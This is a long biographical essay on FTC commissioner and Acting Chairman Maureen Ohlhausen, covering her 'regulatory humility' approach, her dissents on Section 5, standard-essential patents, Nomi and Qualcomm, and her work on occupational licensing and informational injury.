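# Maureen Ohlhausen: FTC official, Acting Chairman and antitrust lawyer

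## The FTC and Ohlhausen's route to it, 1984–2012

Maureen K. Ohlhausen is an American lawyer who has spent most of her career working for, or advising companies about, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces civil antitrust law and consumer protection law. She joined its staff in 1997 and, by the FTC's count, stayed for eleven years. A Republican, she returned to serve as a commissioner from April 2012 to September 2018. From January 2017 until the spring of 2018 she led the agency as Acting Chairman, a sitting commissioner whom the president designates to run the FTC until a chair takes office. She now co-chairs the antitrust practice at the law firm Wilson Sonsini. In each of these roles she has argued that a regulator should act only on evidence of harm and under rules it has stated in advance.

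### How the FTC works

The FTC enforces antitrust and consumer protection law. In its antitrust work, which it shares with the Department of Justice, it challenges mergers and business conduct that damage competition. In consumer protection, it pursues fraud, misleading advertising and, since the late 1990s, the mishandling of personal data. The FTC Act provides for five commissioners, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. They serve seven-year terms that end in different years. No more than three may belong to one party, so presidents have to fill some seats from outside their own.

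Most of the agency's power comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition" and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The first phrase belongs to the antitrust mission. It covers whatever the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, forbids, and it reaches some way beyond that, though lawyers have never agreed how far. The second phrase covers two separate wrongs. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. Unfairness is harder to pin down, and in 1994 Congress wrote a test for it into the statute. The FTC has to show all of the following:

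- the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury themselves;
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

A shop that keeps its customers' card numbers on an unprotected server is a fairly easy case. Theft of the numbers could cost customers a good deal, they cannot inspect the server, and the shop saves little by comparison from its weak security. The hard cases depend on the meaning of "likely to cause". Under those words the FTC can act before anyone has lost money, but they do not specify how probable the loss must be.

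FTC staff begin a case by collecting documents and testimony. In *Nomination of Maureen K. Ohlhausen*, a set of written answers to senators, Ohlhausen (2018) said that a commissioner then reads the witness declarations, business records and economists' reports, checks them against the statutes and precedents, and votes on whether to issue a complaint, what violations to allege and where to bring the case. Many companies settle at this stage by accepting a consent order, which binds them to the FTC's terms without a trial, typically for twenty years. If a company fights, the commissioners can send the case for trial before a federal judge or an administrative law judge inside the agency. The administrative law judge hears the evidence and rules, either side can appeal to the commissioners, and a company that loses there can go on to a federal court of appeals.

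In the FTC's administrative process, the commissioners who voted to bring a complaint also decide the appeal. *Maureen Ohlhausen*, a 2018 profile on The Vetting Room, a site that follows judicial nominations, reported that in ten years the commissioners had never rejected a case they had authorised. Critics called the process a rubber stamp. Ohlhausen replied in a 2016 article with a study of how such cases had ended, and concluded that the process was useful in developing the law. The ten-year record does not settle the dispute, because it could mean either that the commissioners authorise only strong cases or that they do not change their minds.

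In her answers to the senators, Ohlhausen supported keeping the FTC independent. She wrote that independence lowers the risk of politics distorting competition law in mergers where large sums and whole communities are at stake, and that it matters particularly when commissioners act as judges.

### Training and staff posts

Ohlhausen graduated from the University of Virginia in 1984 and spent three years at CT Corporation, helping lawyers with corporate paperwork such as articles of incorporation. In 1991 she earned a law degree from George Mason University, a school known for applying economics to law. *Nominations to the U.S. Department of Commerce and the Federal Trade Commission* (2012), the printed record of her confirmation hearing, includes the form she completed for the Senate Commerce Committee, which gives the fullest account of her career between law school and her nomination.

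Her first legal job was a year's clerkship with Judge Robert Yock at the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the US government. She helped with several trials and drafted opinions, many of them on government contracts. In 1992 she moved to the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, which hears many challenges to federal agencies' decisions, and stayed for five years. For the first two she was a staff attorney, writing memoranda for three-judge panels on motions, emergencies and cases to be decided without oral argument. She clerked for Judge David Sentelle in 1994–1995. For her last two years she was special assistant to Sentelle and to the panel of judges that appointed independent counsels, the outside prosecutors who at that time investigated senior officials.

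Ohlhausen worked at a court that reviewed agency decisions before she worked for an agency. Her first FTC post, in the General Counsel's Office in 1997, also dealt with the limits of agency power, since part of her job was to advise on the extent of the FTC's authority. From 1998 to 2001 she advised Commissioner Orson Swindle, a Republican, on both antitrust and consumer protection. She then joined the Office of Policy Planning, became its deputy director in 2003 and directed it from 2004 to 2008.

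The Office of Policy Planning is a small unit that studies new markets and advises on policy but does not prosecute companies. Ohlhausen had a staff of five attorneys there and drew on the rest of the agency for larger projects. The office holds workshops, writes reports, and sends comments to legislatures and other regulators when a proposed law would restrict competition. Her publications from those years, which give a fair idea of the office's subjects, covered state limits on shipping wine directly to consumers, competition among real estate brokers, and who should bear political responsibility when a state restricts competition. In 2006 she testified to Congress for the FTC on real estate brokerage and on contact lenses.

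In several of these projects, a government rule was the obstacle to competition. That experience probably shaped her later caution about new regulation, although she had spent three years advising Swindle and probably already had views on the subject when she arrived.

### The 2007 broadband report

Her largest project as director concerned network neutrality, the proposal that companies selling internet access should not be allowed to discriminate among the data they carry. Supporters feared that a cable or telephone company would block or slow services that competed with its own, or charge websites for faster delivery. Congress had considered such rules in 2006 without passing them. That August, the FTC's chairman, Deborah Platt Majoras, created an Internet Access Task Force and put Ohlhausen in charge.

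The FTC had only recently acquired a clear role in the field. Its enforcement powers do not cover common carriers, a legal category that includes traditional telephone service, and for years it was unclear how much of the internet access business was exempt. From about 2000 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, began to classify broadband as an "information service" instead. The Supreme Court upheld the first of those decisions in 2005. The change freed broadband companies from common carrier duties and brought them under the FTC's authority.

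The task force first studied internet service provided by cities, then produced the FTC's *Broadband Connectivity Competition Policy* (2007). The staff based it on a two-day workshop in February 2007, public comments, meetings with interested parties and their own research. The workshop speakers came from consumer groups, universities and companies on both sides of the neutrality debate, including Google, Amazon, Verizon and Comcast. The staff judged practices by their effect on consumer welfare in the economist's sense, meaning price, quality and choice. They did not try to weigh that against free expression, which many supporters of neutrality rules cared about most. They did no empirical study of competition in local broadband markets and relied largely on national trends, including FCC estimates that by 2006 telephone companies could offer broadband to 79 percent of the households they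 served and cable companies to 93 percent of theirs.

The staff's main conclusion was that nobody could yet tell whether the feared practices would hurt consumers. A broadband company that also sells video has a reason to obstruct rival video services, but also a reason to leave them alone, since customers pay for access to the things they want to watch. The staff could not tell in the abstract which incentive would be stronger. The effects of paid priority were just as uncertain. It might finance better networks and help services that cannot tolerate delay, such as internet telephony, but it might also shut out new websites that could not afford the fee, or tempt companies to neglect traffic without priority.

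The staff therefore advised lawmakers to "proceed with caution" before imposing broad rules in advance. They knew of no significant market failure or demonstrated consumer harm, and they argued that general rules have side effects that may take years to appear and are hard to reverse. Lawmakers who wanted to act could look for ways to bring in more competitors, for instance by freeing radio spectrum for wireless services, though the staff endorsed no particular scheme. In the meantime, the FTC would examine suspect conduct case by case, after the fact, and would police what broadband companies told their customers. The staff acknowledged that their approach carried a risk, and said that anyone who chose to wait should first ask whether a later law could still undo the business deals and network designs that had developed by then.

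The FTC (2007) announced that all five commissioners had voted to release the report, but Jon Leibowitz raised a substantial objection in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Jon Leibowitz Regarding the Staff Report*. He agreed that consumer protection law could probably deal with companies that hid the terms of their service, but he doubted that antitrust law could deal with the remaining problems. If a local monopolist blocked a competing service, the FTC would generally have to prove its case under the "rule of reason", a full weighing of harms against benefits. He expected that to be "drawn out, uncertain and expensive", and a small internet company might not survive the wait.

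His other worry was about websites more than subscribers. Once a household has picked a broadband company, websites can reach it only through that company. A provider can therefore compete for customers and still hold a monopoly over access to those it has won. If it charged websites for that access, they would pass on the cost or invest less in new products, and Leibowitz was not sure antitrust law covered such charges. He thought the FTC might use Section 5, which is broader, against some of this conduct, but noted that the remedy would usually be only an order to stop.

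The two sides read much the same FCC figures differently. The staff stressed growth, falling prices and new wireless entrants, while Leibowitz stressed that cable and telephone companies still supplied 95.5 percent of broadband connections, which made nearly all local markets "duopolies at best". The figures could not show how hard two companies competed in a given town. In an interview for CircleID's *FTC Report on Broadband Resurrects Freedom of Service Information* (2007), Ohlhausen said the staff had not tried to find out because defining a market had not seemed necessary and a study of actual practices would have been expensive and slow.

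That is a reasonable account of a small office's constraints, but it weakens the report's strongest point, that the staff were unaware of demonstrated harm, because they had not examined the markets in question. A policy of waiting for evidence depends on somebody being paid to collect it. Supporters of neutrality rules also lacked evidence, since they had no measurements of what those rules would do. Public Knowledge (2007), an advocacy group that favoured such rules, complained more bluntly that the staff had taken 165 pages to repeat the call for caution Majoras had made in a speech the previous August.

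Readers could disagree about how far the report reflects Ohlhausen's own views. It lists sixteen other drafters and contributors, and it carries a notice that the views are those of the staff. But she led the work and defended it in public, and its reasoning is very close to what she later called regulatory humility.

### Private practice and the Republican seat

Ohlhausen left the FTC in 2008. She spent most of 2009 as technology policy counsel at the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, and then became a partner at Wilkinson Barker Knauer, a Washington firm specialising in telecommunications. She headed its FTC practice and advised companies on privacy, data security, advertising and antitrust investigations.

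President Obama sent her nomination to the Senate on July 21, 2011. The White House's *Presidential Nominations Sent to the Senate* (2011) lists it as a seven-year term from September 26, 2011, replacing William Kovacic, whose term was expiring. The commission already had three Democrats, including Leibowitz, by then its chairman, so the law barred Obama from adding a fourth.

The hearing, on November 15, was friendly. Ohlhausen told the Senate Commerce Committee that she believed in strong antitrust enforcement and that its purpose was to protect consumers, "not particular competitors". She said the FTC's task on privacy was to help people protect their information without reducing the benefits they got from new technology or hampering innovation. Senator Barbara Boxer, a California Democrat, announced before the testimony that she would support all the nominees.

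Kovacic's seat stood empty for nearly six months, according to the technology policy group TechFreedom. In *Congress Finally Appoints Ohlhausen to FTC*, the group welcomed her appointment but complained that the vote should have come months earlier. The Senate confirmed her unanimously on March 29, 2012, the FTC (2012) reported, and she took office on April 4. Her term had been running since the previous September, which left her about six and a half years.

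## Her case for a restrained FTC and her colleagues' case against it, 2012–2017

Democrats chaired the FTC from Ohlhausen's arrival until January 2017. They also held a majority of the seats, except for about a year from early 2013, when each party had two. She voted with them in most cases. Her dissents were usually about how much the agency had to know, and how much it had to tell companies, before it used its powers.

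### Regulatory humility

Ohlhausen called her approach regulatory humility. In a March 2017 speech, she explained it as "understanding the limits of our own knowledge" when deciding whether to use the FTC's authority. She warned fellow enforcers against rushing to adopt a "shiny new theory". She said their cases cost other people a lot of money and every antitrust case is serious for the companies involved.

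Ohlhausen's underlying argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that no central planner can collect the knowledge that millions of buyers and sellers use in their daily decisions. Ohlhausen (2015) drew on him in *Regulatory Humility in Practice*, a talk at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. A regulator writing a rule for a whole industry faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale. It has to find out how the industry works, something companies and their customers know best, and then guess how the industry will change. A month earlier, in *Three Regulatory Principles to Promote Innovation*, Ohlhausen (2015) had argued that regulators cannot predict how technology will develop.

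Her favourite image for the result was the bed of Procrustes, the blacksmith of Greek myth who stretched his guests or cut off their legs to make them fit it. In *The Procrustean Problem with Prescriptive Regulation*, Ohlhausen warned that detailed rules for fast-changing industries risk doing the same to businesses. She had first made the comparison in March 2014 at a conference of the Free State Foundation, a free-market think tank. The foundation's *Procrustes at the FCC* (2014) recommended the speech as required reading for the FCC.

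Her example in the speech was *Verizon v. FCC*, the January 2014 decision in which a federal appeals court struck down most of the FCC's network neutrality rules. She made too much of the case, which is poor evidence that the FCC misunderstood the industry. The FCC lost because it misjudged its legal powers, imposing common carrier duties on broadband after classifying it as exempt from them. The judges accepted that the FCC had reasonable grounds to fear that broadband companies would interfere with traffic.

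Ohlhausen preferred to let companies act and to sue the ones that did harm. An agency that works this way needs to understand only one company's conduct and its effects, and a mistake does not bind an entire industry. She wanted evidence that the conduct had injured consumers or probably would, not just a plausible story about what might go wrong. MLex's *Self-restraint important part of FTC's success, Ohlhausen says* (March 2016) reported her view that the FTC had done best when it concentrated on clear harms and kept its administrative court for emerging questions of law.

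Edith Ramirez, who succeeded Leibowitz as chair in 2013, saw more danger in waiting, at least with personal data. Technology Liberation Front's *What's at Stake with the FTC's Internet of Things Workshop* (2013), a blog post that sided with Ohlhausen, quoted Ramirez's argument that "Information that is not collected in the first place can't be misused". Ramirez thought companies should not keep data just in case it proved useful. Ohlhausen credited much of the internet's success to the freedom to try things whose value nobody could yet demonstrate. The disagreement depends partly on whether harm can be traced and repaired afterwards. A shopper can get a refund for a faulty product, but someone whose medical history has leaked cannot make it private again and may never learn which company lost it.

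Ohlhausen favored case-by-case enforcement, even though it gives companies less warning than rules do and she wanted them to have warning. To address this, she argued that the FTC should publish the general conditions under which it would sue, without prescribing how anyone should run a business. Much of her disagreement with her colleagues over antitrust was about the lack of such guidance.

### The case for a broad Section 5

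Her colleagues started from the wording of the statute and Congress's reasons for choosing it. By the early 1910s, many members of Congress thought that judges were reading the Sherman Act too narrowly. An early draft of the FTC Act banned "unfair competition", but that phrase already had a settled meaning in the courts. Ferguson (2026) recounts in *Prepared Remarks of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* that Congress substituted "unfair methods of competition" so that judges would not simply apply the old definition. Ferguson is a Republican, and Lina Khan, the Democrat who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, relied on much the same history. In *FTC Chair Khan on the Enforcement Policy Regarding Unfair Methods of Competition*, Khan argued that in 1914 Congress had created new law as well as a new agency. On that view, a commissioner who enforces only the Sherman Act fails to enforce part of the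 law Congress assigned to the FTC.

The Supreme Court gave this reading some support in 1972, when it held that the FTC could consider more than antitrust in finding a practice unfair. The limited penalties support it too, because an agency can more safely try out a new theory when a losing defendant only has to stop what it was doing. Private plaintiffs cannot sue under Section 5, and the FTC cannot use it to collect the triple damages available under the antitrust laws.

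The FTC then lost three cases in the federal appeals courts between 1980 and 1984. *Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2026), a paper from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, attributes the defeats to the lack of a clear line between proper and improper conduct, which left companies unable to comply and the FTC's discretion unlimited. In the last of the three, the judges said the agency had to give businesses "an inkling as to what they can lawfully do". Ohlhausen quoted that passage in her first major dissent. She accepted that Section 5 reached somewhat beyond the Sherman Act, but argued that the FTC should say how far before using that additional authority.

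### Standard-essential patents

Phones from different makers can join the same network because they follow the same technical standard. Engineers from competing companies agree on these standards in bodies such as the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), and the designs they choose often include patented inventions. A standard-essential patent covers an invention that any product built to the standard must use.

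Adoption makes such a patent much more valuable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a patented method saves a manufacturer 50 cents per phone compared with the best alternative. Before the standard is set, no manufacturer would pay more than 50 cents for it. Once the method is in the standard, a phone without it cannot connect. If the patent owner can persuade a court to ban the phone, a manufacturer that earns $40 on each one would pay many times 50 cents to stay on sale. Economists call this hold-up. To prevent it, many standards bodies ask patent owners, before adopting their technology, to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. The promise rarely includes a price, and in the disputes that reached the FTC it included nothing about injunctions, the court orders that stop a company from selling an infringing product.

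The FTC took up that gap in November 2012, while reviewing an acquisition by the German engineering company Robert Bosch. Bosch was buying a business that made equipment for servicing car air conditioning and had sued competitors over patents that might have been essential to an industry standard. The majority treated seeking an injunction against a "willing licensee", a company ready to pay a FRAND rate, as a possible violation of Section 5, and Bosch agreed to give up such claims.

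In *Statement of Commissioner Maureen K. Ohlhausen*, Ohlhausen supported the merger part of the settlement and rejected the patent part. She wrote that the policy "appears to lack regulatory humility" because it implied that the FTC knew better than the courts when an injunction was appropriate. Only months earlier, all the commissioners had told Congress that federal courts had the tools to deal with patent hold-up. She also feared that the FTC would end up policing ordinary breaches of contract.

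### Google and Motorola

The larger case followed on January 3, 2013. Google had bought Motorola Mobility for $12.5 billion the year before and inherited a set of lawsuits. Motorola had promised FRAND licences on patents for cellular, video and Wi-Fi standards, then sought orders that would have kept the iPhone and the Xbox off the American market. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2013) gives the majority's reasoning. Motorola's promises had persuaded the standards bodies to adopt its patents, and manufacturers had then built products they could not cheaply redesign. Manufacturers facing a ban were likely to accept higher royalties than the patents were worth and pass some of the cost on to customers. Some might also leave the market or stop trusting standards.

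The investigators had found no sign that Motorola acted in bad faith when it made the promises. That mattered because the court decisions the majority relied on, all under the Sherman Act, involved deception before a standard was adopted. The majority used Section 5 to cover opportunism that began later. It also charged an unfair practice under the consumer protection half of the section.

Under the settlement, Google had to offer a full written licence at least six months before seeking an injunction, and binding arbitration at least sixty days before. It could seek an injunction sooner only in narrow circumstances, such as when the other company refused a licence on any terms or rejected terms set by a court. The order provided a procedure for reaching a FRAND price but did not define one, and it left Google free to sue for damages.

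Ohlhausen cast the only vote against the settlement. In her dissenting statement (Ohlhausen, 2013), she complained that other patent owners could not tell from it when they might safely go to court. The majority had said it would sue in "appropriate circumstances", and she argued that its few examples of an unwilling licensee left most situations open. She also objected that the majority had added an unfair-practice charge for conduct much like Bosch's without explaining why.

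She argued next that the FTC was contradicting the courts. A federal judge in Wisconsin had held that Motorola's promises to two of the standards bodies did not prevent it from seeking an injunction. The judge had also found that Apple would not commit to a court-set royalty above $1 per phone, yet the FTC said Apple had been a willing licensee at all relevant times. Her argument about Apple was much stronger than the FTC's, because the FTC's own order allowed an injunction against a company that refused court-set terms. But the courts disagreed about what the promises meant. Rosch (2013), in *Separate Statement of Commissioner J. Thomas Rosch*, cited a ruling by Judge Richard Posner, who could not see how a FRAND promise allowed an injunction against a company willing to pay a FRAND royalty.

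On the unfair-practice charge, Ohlhausen argued that "consumers" in the statute meant people who use products, and that the FTC was stretching the word to protect Apple and Microsoft. She called the harm to shoppers speculative, partly because courts rarely granted injunctions on these patents. Rosch replied that the unfairness test covers likely injury as well as past injury. Neither gave figures for the losses the threats had caused. Five months later the International Trade Commission (ITC), which can bar infringing imports, ordered a ban on some older iPhones and iPads over a Samsung standard-essential patent. The threat was therefore more real than she had suggested. But the US Trade Representative vetoed the ban in August 2013, which fits her view that other institutions could handle the problem.

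Her last objection on the facts was that Motorola had broken no clear promise. In 2008, the FTC had reached a settlement with N-Data, a patent owner that had abandoned a specific offer to license for a one-time fee of $1,000. Motorola had made no comparable statement about injunctions, and ETSI had considered banning them in the 1990s but dropped the idea.

The underlying argument was constitutional. The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, which includes filing lawsuits. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases of the 1960s, people are generally immune from liability for petitioning. The Wisconsin judge had already dismissed Apple's antitrust claims against Motorola for that reason. Rosch pointed to earlier FTC cases against companies that sued customers in distant courts, but he acknowledged that nobody had raised the doctrine in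 them, so they do little to settle whether it applies.

A better reply is that a company can agree to give up its right to sue. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, accepted a version of this argument when it upheld a jury verdict that Motorola had broken its FRAND promises to Microsoft, partly by seeking injunctions. The ruling supports the majority's reading of the promises. It also fits Ohlhausen's view of who should enforce them, because Microsoft had won a contract case, and she had distinguished private contract claims from liability under a statute.

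Rosch voted for the settlement because of the unfair-practice charge. Like Ohlhausen, he could not identify "limiting principles" for the other charge, which was her main worry about it. He suggested that the FTC might confine such claims to companies with monopoly or near-monopoly power.

### The 2015 policy statement

In a July 2013 speech to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Ohlhausen proposed her own limits on the FTC's use of Section 5 beyond the antitrust laws. She wanted the agency to act only against substantial harm, on robust economic evidence, and after giving clear guidance. In August 2015 the commission issued its first general statement on unfair methods of competition, which was one page long. The commission said it would aim to promote consumer welfare, weigh harm to competition against business justifications in a way "similar to the rule of reason", and be less likely to use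 Section 5 alone where the Sherman or Clayton Act was sufficient.

Ohlhausen cast the only vote against the one-page statement, which passed 4–1. She thought it was too short and abstract to guide anyone. It gave no examples of lawful and unlawful conduct and did not require the harm to be substantial, and the FTC had not sought public comment on it. She also considered "less likely" a weak commitment, since the FTC could still choose Section 5 when it doubted that it could win under the Sherman Act. Ramirez preferred to develop the law through cases, as judges do, and thought a more detailed code would defeat the purpose of a flexible statute. Joshua Wright, the other Republican, had campaigned for guidance as long as Ohlhausen had, but he voted for the statement.

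### Nomi and the cost of a broken promise

The Nomi case, from April 2015, was a harder test of her demand for evidence of harm because the company had plainly said something untrue. Nomi Technologies helped shops track customers' movements using signals from their phones. Its privacy policy promised that people could opt out on its website or at any shop using the service. The website option worked, but the shops offered no way to opt out. The FTC charged Nomi with deception and settled the case by a 3–2 vote.

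In her dissent, Ohlhausen stressed that no law required Nomi to offer an opt-out. The company had tried to do more than it had to, gained nothing from its mistake, and harmed nobody as far as the FTC could show. She thought punishing it would lead other companies to promise less. Wright, who also dissented, noted that about 3.8 percent of visitors to the privacy page had opted out online, which suggested to him that people who cared about opting out had been able to.

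The majority answered that the law presumes an express promise matters to consumers, and that anyone who had waited to make the choice in a shop had lost the chance. The online figure could not include those people. The majority had the stronger legal argument, since deception, unlike unfairness, does not require proof of injury. Ohlhausen's argument was about which cases deserve the FTC's time. It depends on her prediction that companies would write weaker privacy policies after Nomi, and she had little evidence for that.

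### Qualcomm

Her last major dissent before she took over the agency was in a much larger case involving the same patent questions. Qualcomm sells modem chips, which connect phones to cellular networks, and owns many patents essential to cellular standards. On January 17, 2017, three days before President Trump took office, Ramirez and Terrell McSweeny voted to sue the company, and Ohlhausen voted against.

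The FTC objected that Qualcomm sold chips only to phone makers that also took a licence to its patents, a policy called "no license, no chips". It also objected that Qualcomm refused to license rival chipmakers and had given Apple large payments to buy its chips exclusively. According to the FTC, phone makers accepted inflated royalties because they could not risk losing Qualcomm's chips. They owed those royalties even on phones with a rival's chip, so the excess worked like a tax on rivals' sales. If, to use invented figures again, a fair royalty was $5 per phone and Qualcomm obtained $12, a phone maker would pay Qualcomm a $7 surcharge even when it used a rival's chip.

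Ohlhausen's basic objection to the theory was that the complaint did not allege that Qualcomm charged more than a reasonable royalty. Without an excess charge, she argued, there was no tax. She wrote that she had seen no robust economic evidence that rivals had suffered, and she objected to a separate claim under Section 5 alone. She also criticised the suit's timing and warned that it would weaken American patents abroad. The case continued after she became Acting Chairman because she could not withdraw it without a majority.

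Judge Lucy Koh heard ten days of evidence in January 2019 and ruled for the FTC that May. She found that Qualcomm had used its chip supply to obtain unreasonably high royalties, and ordered it to renegotiate licences and license its rivals. In August 2020 a unanimous Ninth Circuit panel reversed her, holding that Qualcomm had no antitrust duty to license competitors. The judges thought the alleged surcharge did not favour Qualcomm's own chips, because phone makers paid the same royalty whichever chip they bought. They also thought Koh had given too much weight to harm suffered by phone makers, who were Qualcomm's customers, not its competitors. If Qualcomm had broken a FRAND promise, they said, the remedy lay in contract or patent law.

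The reversal vindicates Ohlhausen's judgement that the theory was legally unsound, and its passage on contract law is close to what she had written in Bosch. It gives less support to her claim about the evidence, because the panel disagreed with Koh mainly about which harms count under antitrust law. The panel did not decide whether the royalties were reasonable. It also did not decide whether Section 5 alone could prohibit the conduct, because Koh had ruled under the Sherman Act. The FTC did not ask the Supreme Court to review the case.

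### Section 5 in 2026

When the FTC (2021) withdrew the one-page 2015 statement, Khan and two Democratic colleagues called it shortsighted and said that Congress had told the agency to condemn unfair methods of competition beyond those covered by the older antitrust laws. In November 2022 the FTC issued a sixteen-page replacement that moved away from the rule of reason and extended to "coercive" or "exploitative" conduct. Both votes split along party lines. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the 2022 statement was still in force under Republican leadership as of April 2026. The Chamber dislikes it but concedes that the 2015 statement gave companies little clarity, which was Ohlhausen's complaint at the time. It now wants the FTC to issue guidance on one type of conduct at a time.

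Republican commissioners have not fully returned to her position. In March 2026 Ferguson, then chairman, said the meaning of "unfair" still troubled the agency, courts and businesses. Keith (2026), in *FTC’s Mark Meador Takes a Few Jabs at Lina Khan*, reported that Meador, a Republican commissioner, wants the FTC to use Section 5 in difficult cases and let the results produce clearer rules, whereas Ohlhausen wanted the limits published before the cases. In an October 2026 Law360 article, *Parsing The Latest Signals On FTC Section 5 Enforcement*, lawyers at the firm Axinn advised businesses to expect continued scrutiny of conduct outside traditional antitrust.

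Ohlhausen was still making this argument in August 2026, at a conference on *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court decision that let presidents dismiss FTC commissioners at will. The American Antitrust Institute's *Rapporteur’s Report* (2026) records her criticism of the "on-again, off-again" policy statements and her view that the FTC had used Section 5 more as a business regulator than as an antitrust enforcer. Three other speakers objected, including Leibowitz, who chaired the FTC when she dissented in Bosch.

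## Acting Chairman, 2017–2018

President Trump designated Ohlhausen Acting Chairman on January 25, 2017. After nearly five years of mostly being limited to objecting to other people's cases, she now directed the staff who built them. She doubted how much the agency could know, so one might expect her to bring fewer cases or settle for less. The National Law Review suggested that her appointment might mean relief for companies facing data security cases. In an FTC statement, Ohlhausen promised to protect consumers and competition while minimising the burdens on legitimate business.

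### A commission of two

Ramirez's departure on February 10, 2017, left three seats vacant and only two commissioners, Ohlhausen and Terrell McSweeny, a Democrat. The FTC needs a majority to issue a complaint or accept a settlement, so either commissioner could block one the other wanted. The two even voted, 2–0, to publish a yearly statistical report on mergers (FTC, 2018).

The chair appoints the heads of the bureaus, subject to the commission's approval, and decides without a vote how the staff spend their time. Ohlhausen could therefore change how investigations ran, but she could not sue a company or drop the Qualcomm case on her own.

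Her record is harder to judge because a Democrat approved every case the FTC brought in these months, and a case Ohlhausen did not want would usually have ended without a public vote. Any leniency would show less in the votes than in the charges the FTC left out, the terms it accepted and the deals it let through.

Ohlhausen was Acting Chairman for over a year. Trump chose Joseph Simons, a Republican antitrust lawyer, as the permanent chairman in October 2017, but the Senate did not confirm him until the following April. The FTC's biography of Ohlhausen gives April 2018 as the end of her acting term, but the agency's announcement of her departure gives May 1 (FTC, 2018), and she told senators that the term ended in May. May 1 is the better date because Simons took office that day.

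### Licensing and investigative demands

Ohlhausen's first major initiative, which concerned state governments more than companies, was the Economic Liberty Task Force, announced in February 2017. It dealt with occupational licensing, the rules that forbid people to do certain jobs without a government licence. According to the FTC, nearly 30 percent of American jobs required a licence, up from less than 5 percent in the 1950s. Ohlhausen accepted licensing where it protected health or safety, but in a speech quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *No Need to Restrain “Carpet-bombing … with Ugly Throw Pillows”*, she challenged anyone to explain why the public needed protection from "rogue" interior designers.

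The task force continued the work she had done at the Office of Policy Planning. As before, the FTC could usually only try to persuade states to change their restrictions, because antitrust law largely exempts those that a state adopts as its own policy. The main exception is for licensing boards run by members of the profession without active state supervision. In 2017 the FTC charged Louisiana's board of real estate appraisers with restraining competition over appraisal fees, and Ohlhausen wrote the 2018 opinion rejecting the board's claim to immunity.

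The FTC's summary of the task force's work lists testimony, public events and a report on helping licensed workers, including military spouses, to move between states, but it does not mention any licence that a state abolished as a result. American Action Forum's *FTC Set to Examine Occupational Licensing* reported that Ferguson assigned occupational licensing to a new labour task force in February 2025.

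Her other early reform dealt with civil investigative demands, which are orders to hand over documents or answer questions before any lawsuit. In July 2017 the Bureau of Consumer Protection promised to describe the process in plain language and tell companies more about the purpose of an investigation. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2017), it also planned, where appropriate, to shorten its instructions and the periods its requests covered. Ohlhausen said the changes would reduce unnecessary burdens without compromising the FTC's ability to protect consumers.

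National Law Review's *FTC Announces CID Process Improvements* (2017) called the changes "facially modest" because they did not seem to amend the agency's formal rules, but expected them to give companies meaningful relief. The changes fit Ohlhausen's long-standing complaint that businesses could not tell what the FTC wanted from them. A later chair could easily drop the changes because they were matters of staff practice.

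### What counts as a privacy injury

Ohlhausen's most distinctive project grew out of a case against Vizio that was nearly finished when she took over. Vizio had recorded what people watched on its televisions and sold the information without their knowledge. It agreed to pay $2.2 million to settle with the FTC and New Jersey.

The FTC charged Vizio with deception and unfairness, and Ohlhausen (2017), in *Concurring Statement of Acting Chairman Maureen K. Ohlhausen*, fully supported only the deception charge. She wrote that consumers did not expect a television to report their viewing habits and, had they known, might have bought another model or changed the settings. The unfairness charge also required substantial injury, and the FTC was, for the first time in a complaint, treating viewing habits as sensitive information, as it had treated medical and financial records. She acknowledged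 that there might be good policy reasons for this, and Congress had protected cable subscribers' viewing records in 1984. But the statute does not let the FTC base an unfairness finding primarily on public policy, and she promised to study what counts as substantial injury in cases involving personal information.

Jeff Sovern, a consumer law scholar, thought the statement was probably a sign of how the FTC would handle privacy under Ohlhausen. His *What the Vizio Case May Portend About FTC Privacy Enforcement* drew attention to her doubts about the unfairness charge.

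She gave the subject a name that September. "Informational injury" was her term for the harm people may suffer from privacy and data security incidents. Ohlhausen (2017), in *Painting the Privacy Landscape*, did not try to derive a definition. She went back through the FTC's cases and sorted the alleged harms into five kinds:

- deception or a defeated choice, as when the advertising company Turn kept tracking people who had used its opt-out;
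- financial loss, including time spent dealing with identity theft;
- danger to health or safety, as when stalkers and abusive former spouses used phone records sold by a company called Accusearch;
- unwarranted intrusion, as when software on computers rented from Aaron's franchises let employees take webcam pictures of people at home;
- damage to reputation, as when the drug company Eli Lilly disclosed the email addresses of more than six hundred people using Prozac.

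The list is broader than her critics might have expected, because only one of the kinds is mainly about money. But she said that some of them would not be enough on their own to make a company liable. The FTC had never brought an unfairness case over reputation alone. She did not mention Vizio, whose conduct looks like a mixture of the first and fourth kinds, so the list did not answer the question she had raised in February.

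The first kind also fits poorly with her dissent in Nomi, where she had seen no evidence that a false promise had caused harm. Now she said that a deceptive claim injures consumers who would have chosen differently without it, which is close to the Nomi majority's view. She could have replied that few Nomi customers would have acted differently, but that is a narrower objection than saying there was no harm.

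The FTC held a workshop on informational injury on December 12. In *Remarks at the FTC Informational Injury Workshop* (2017), Ohlhausen asked how the agency might measure these injuries and how people weigh them against the benefits of sharing data. She praised an argument by Thomas Lenard of the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, that privacy is valuable because it reduces harm from the misuse of information. On this view, restricting a harmless use of data has drawbacks and no benefits. But an agency that insists on measurement may neglect injuries that have no dollar value, such as a stranger watching through a webcam, while addressing those that do, such as a stolen tax refund.

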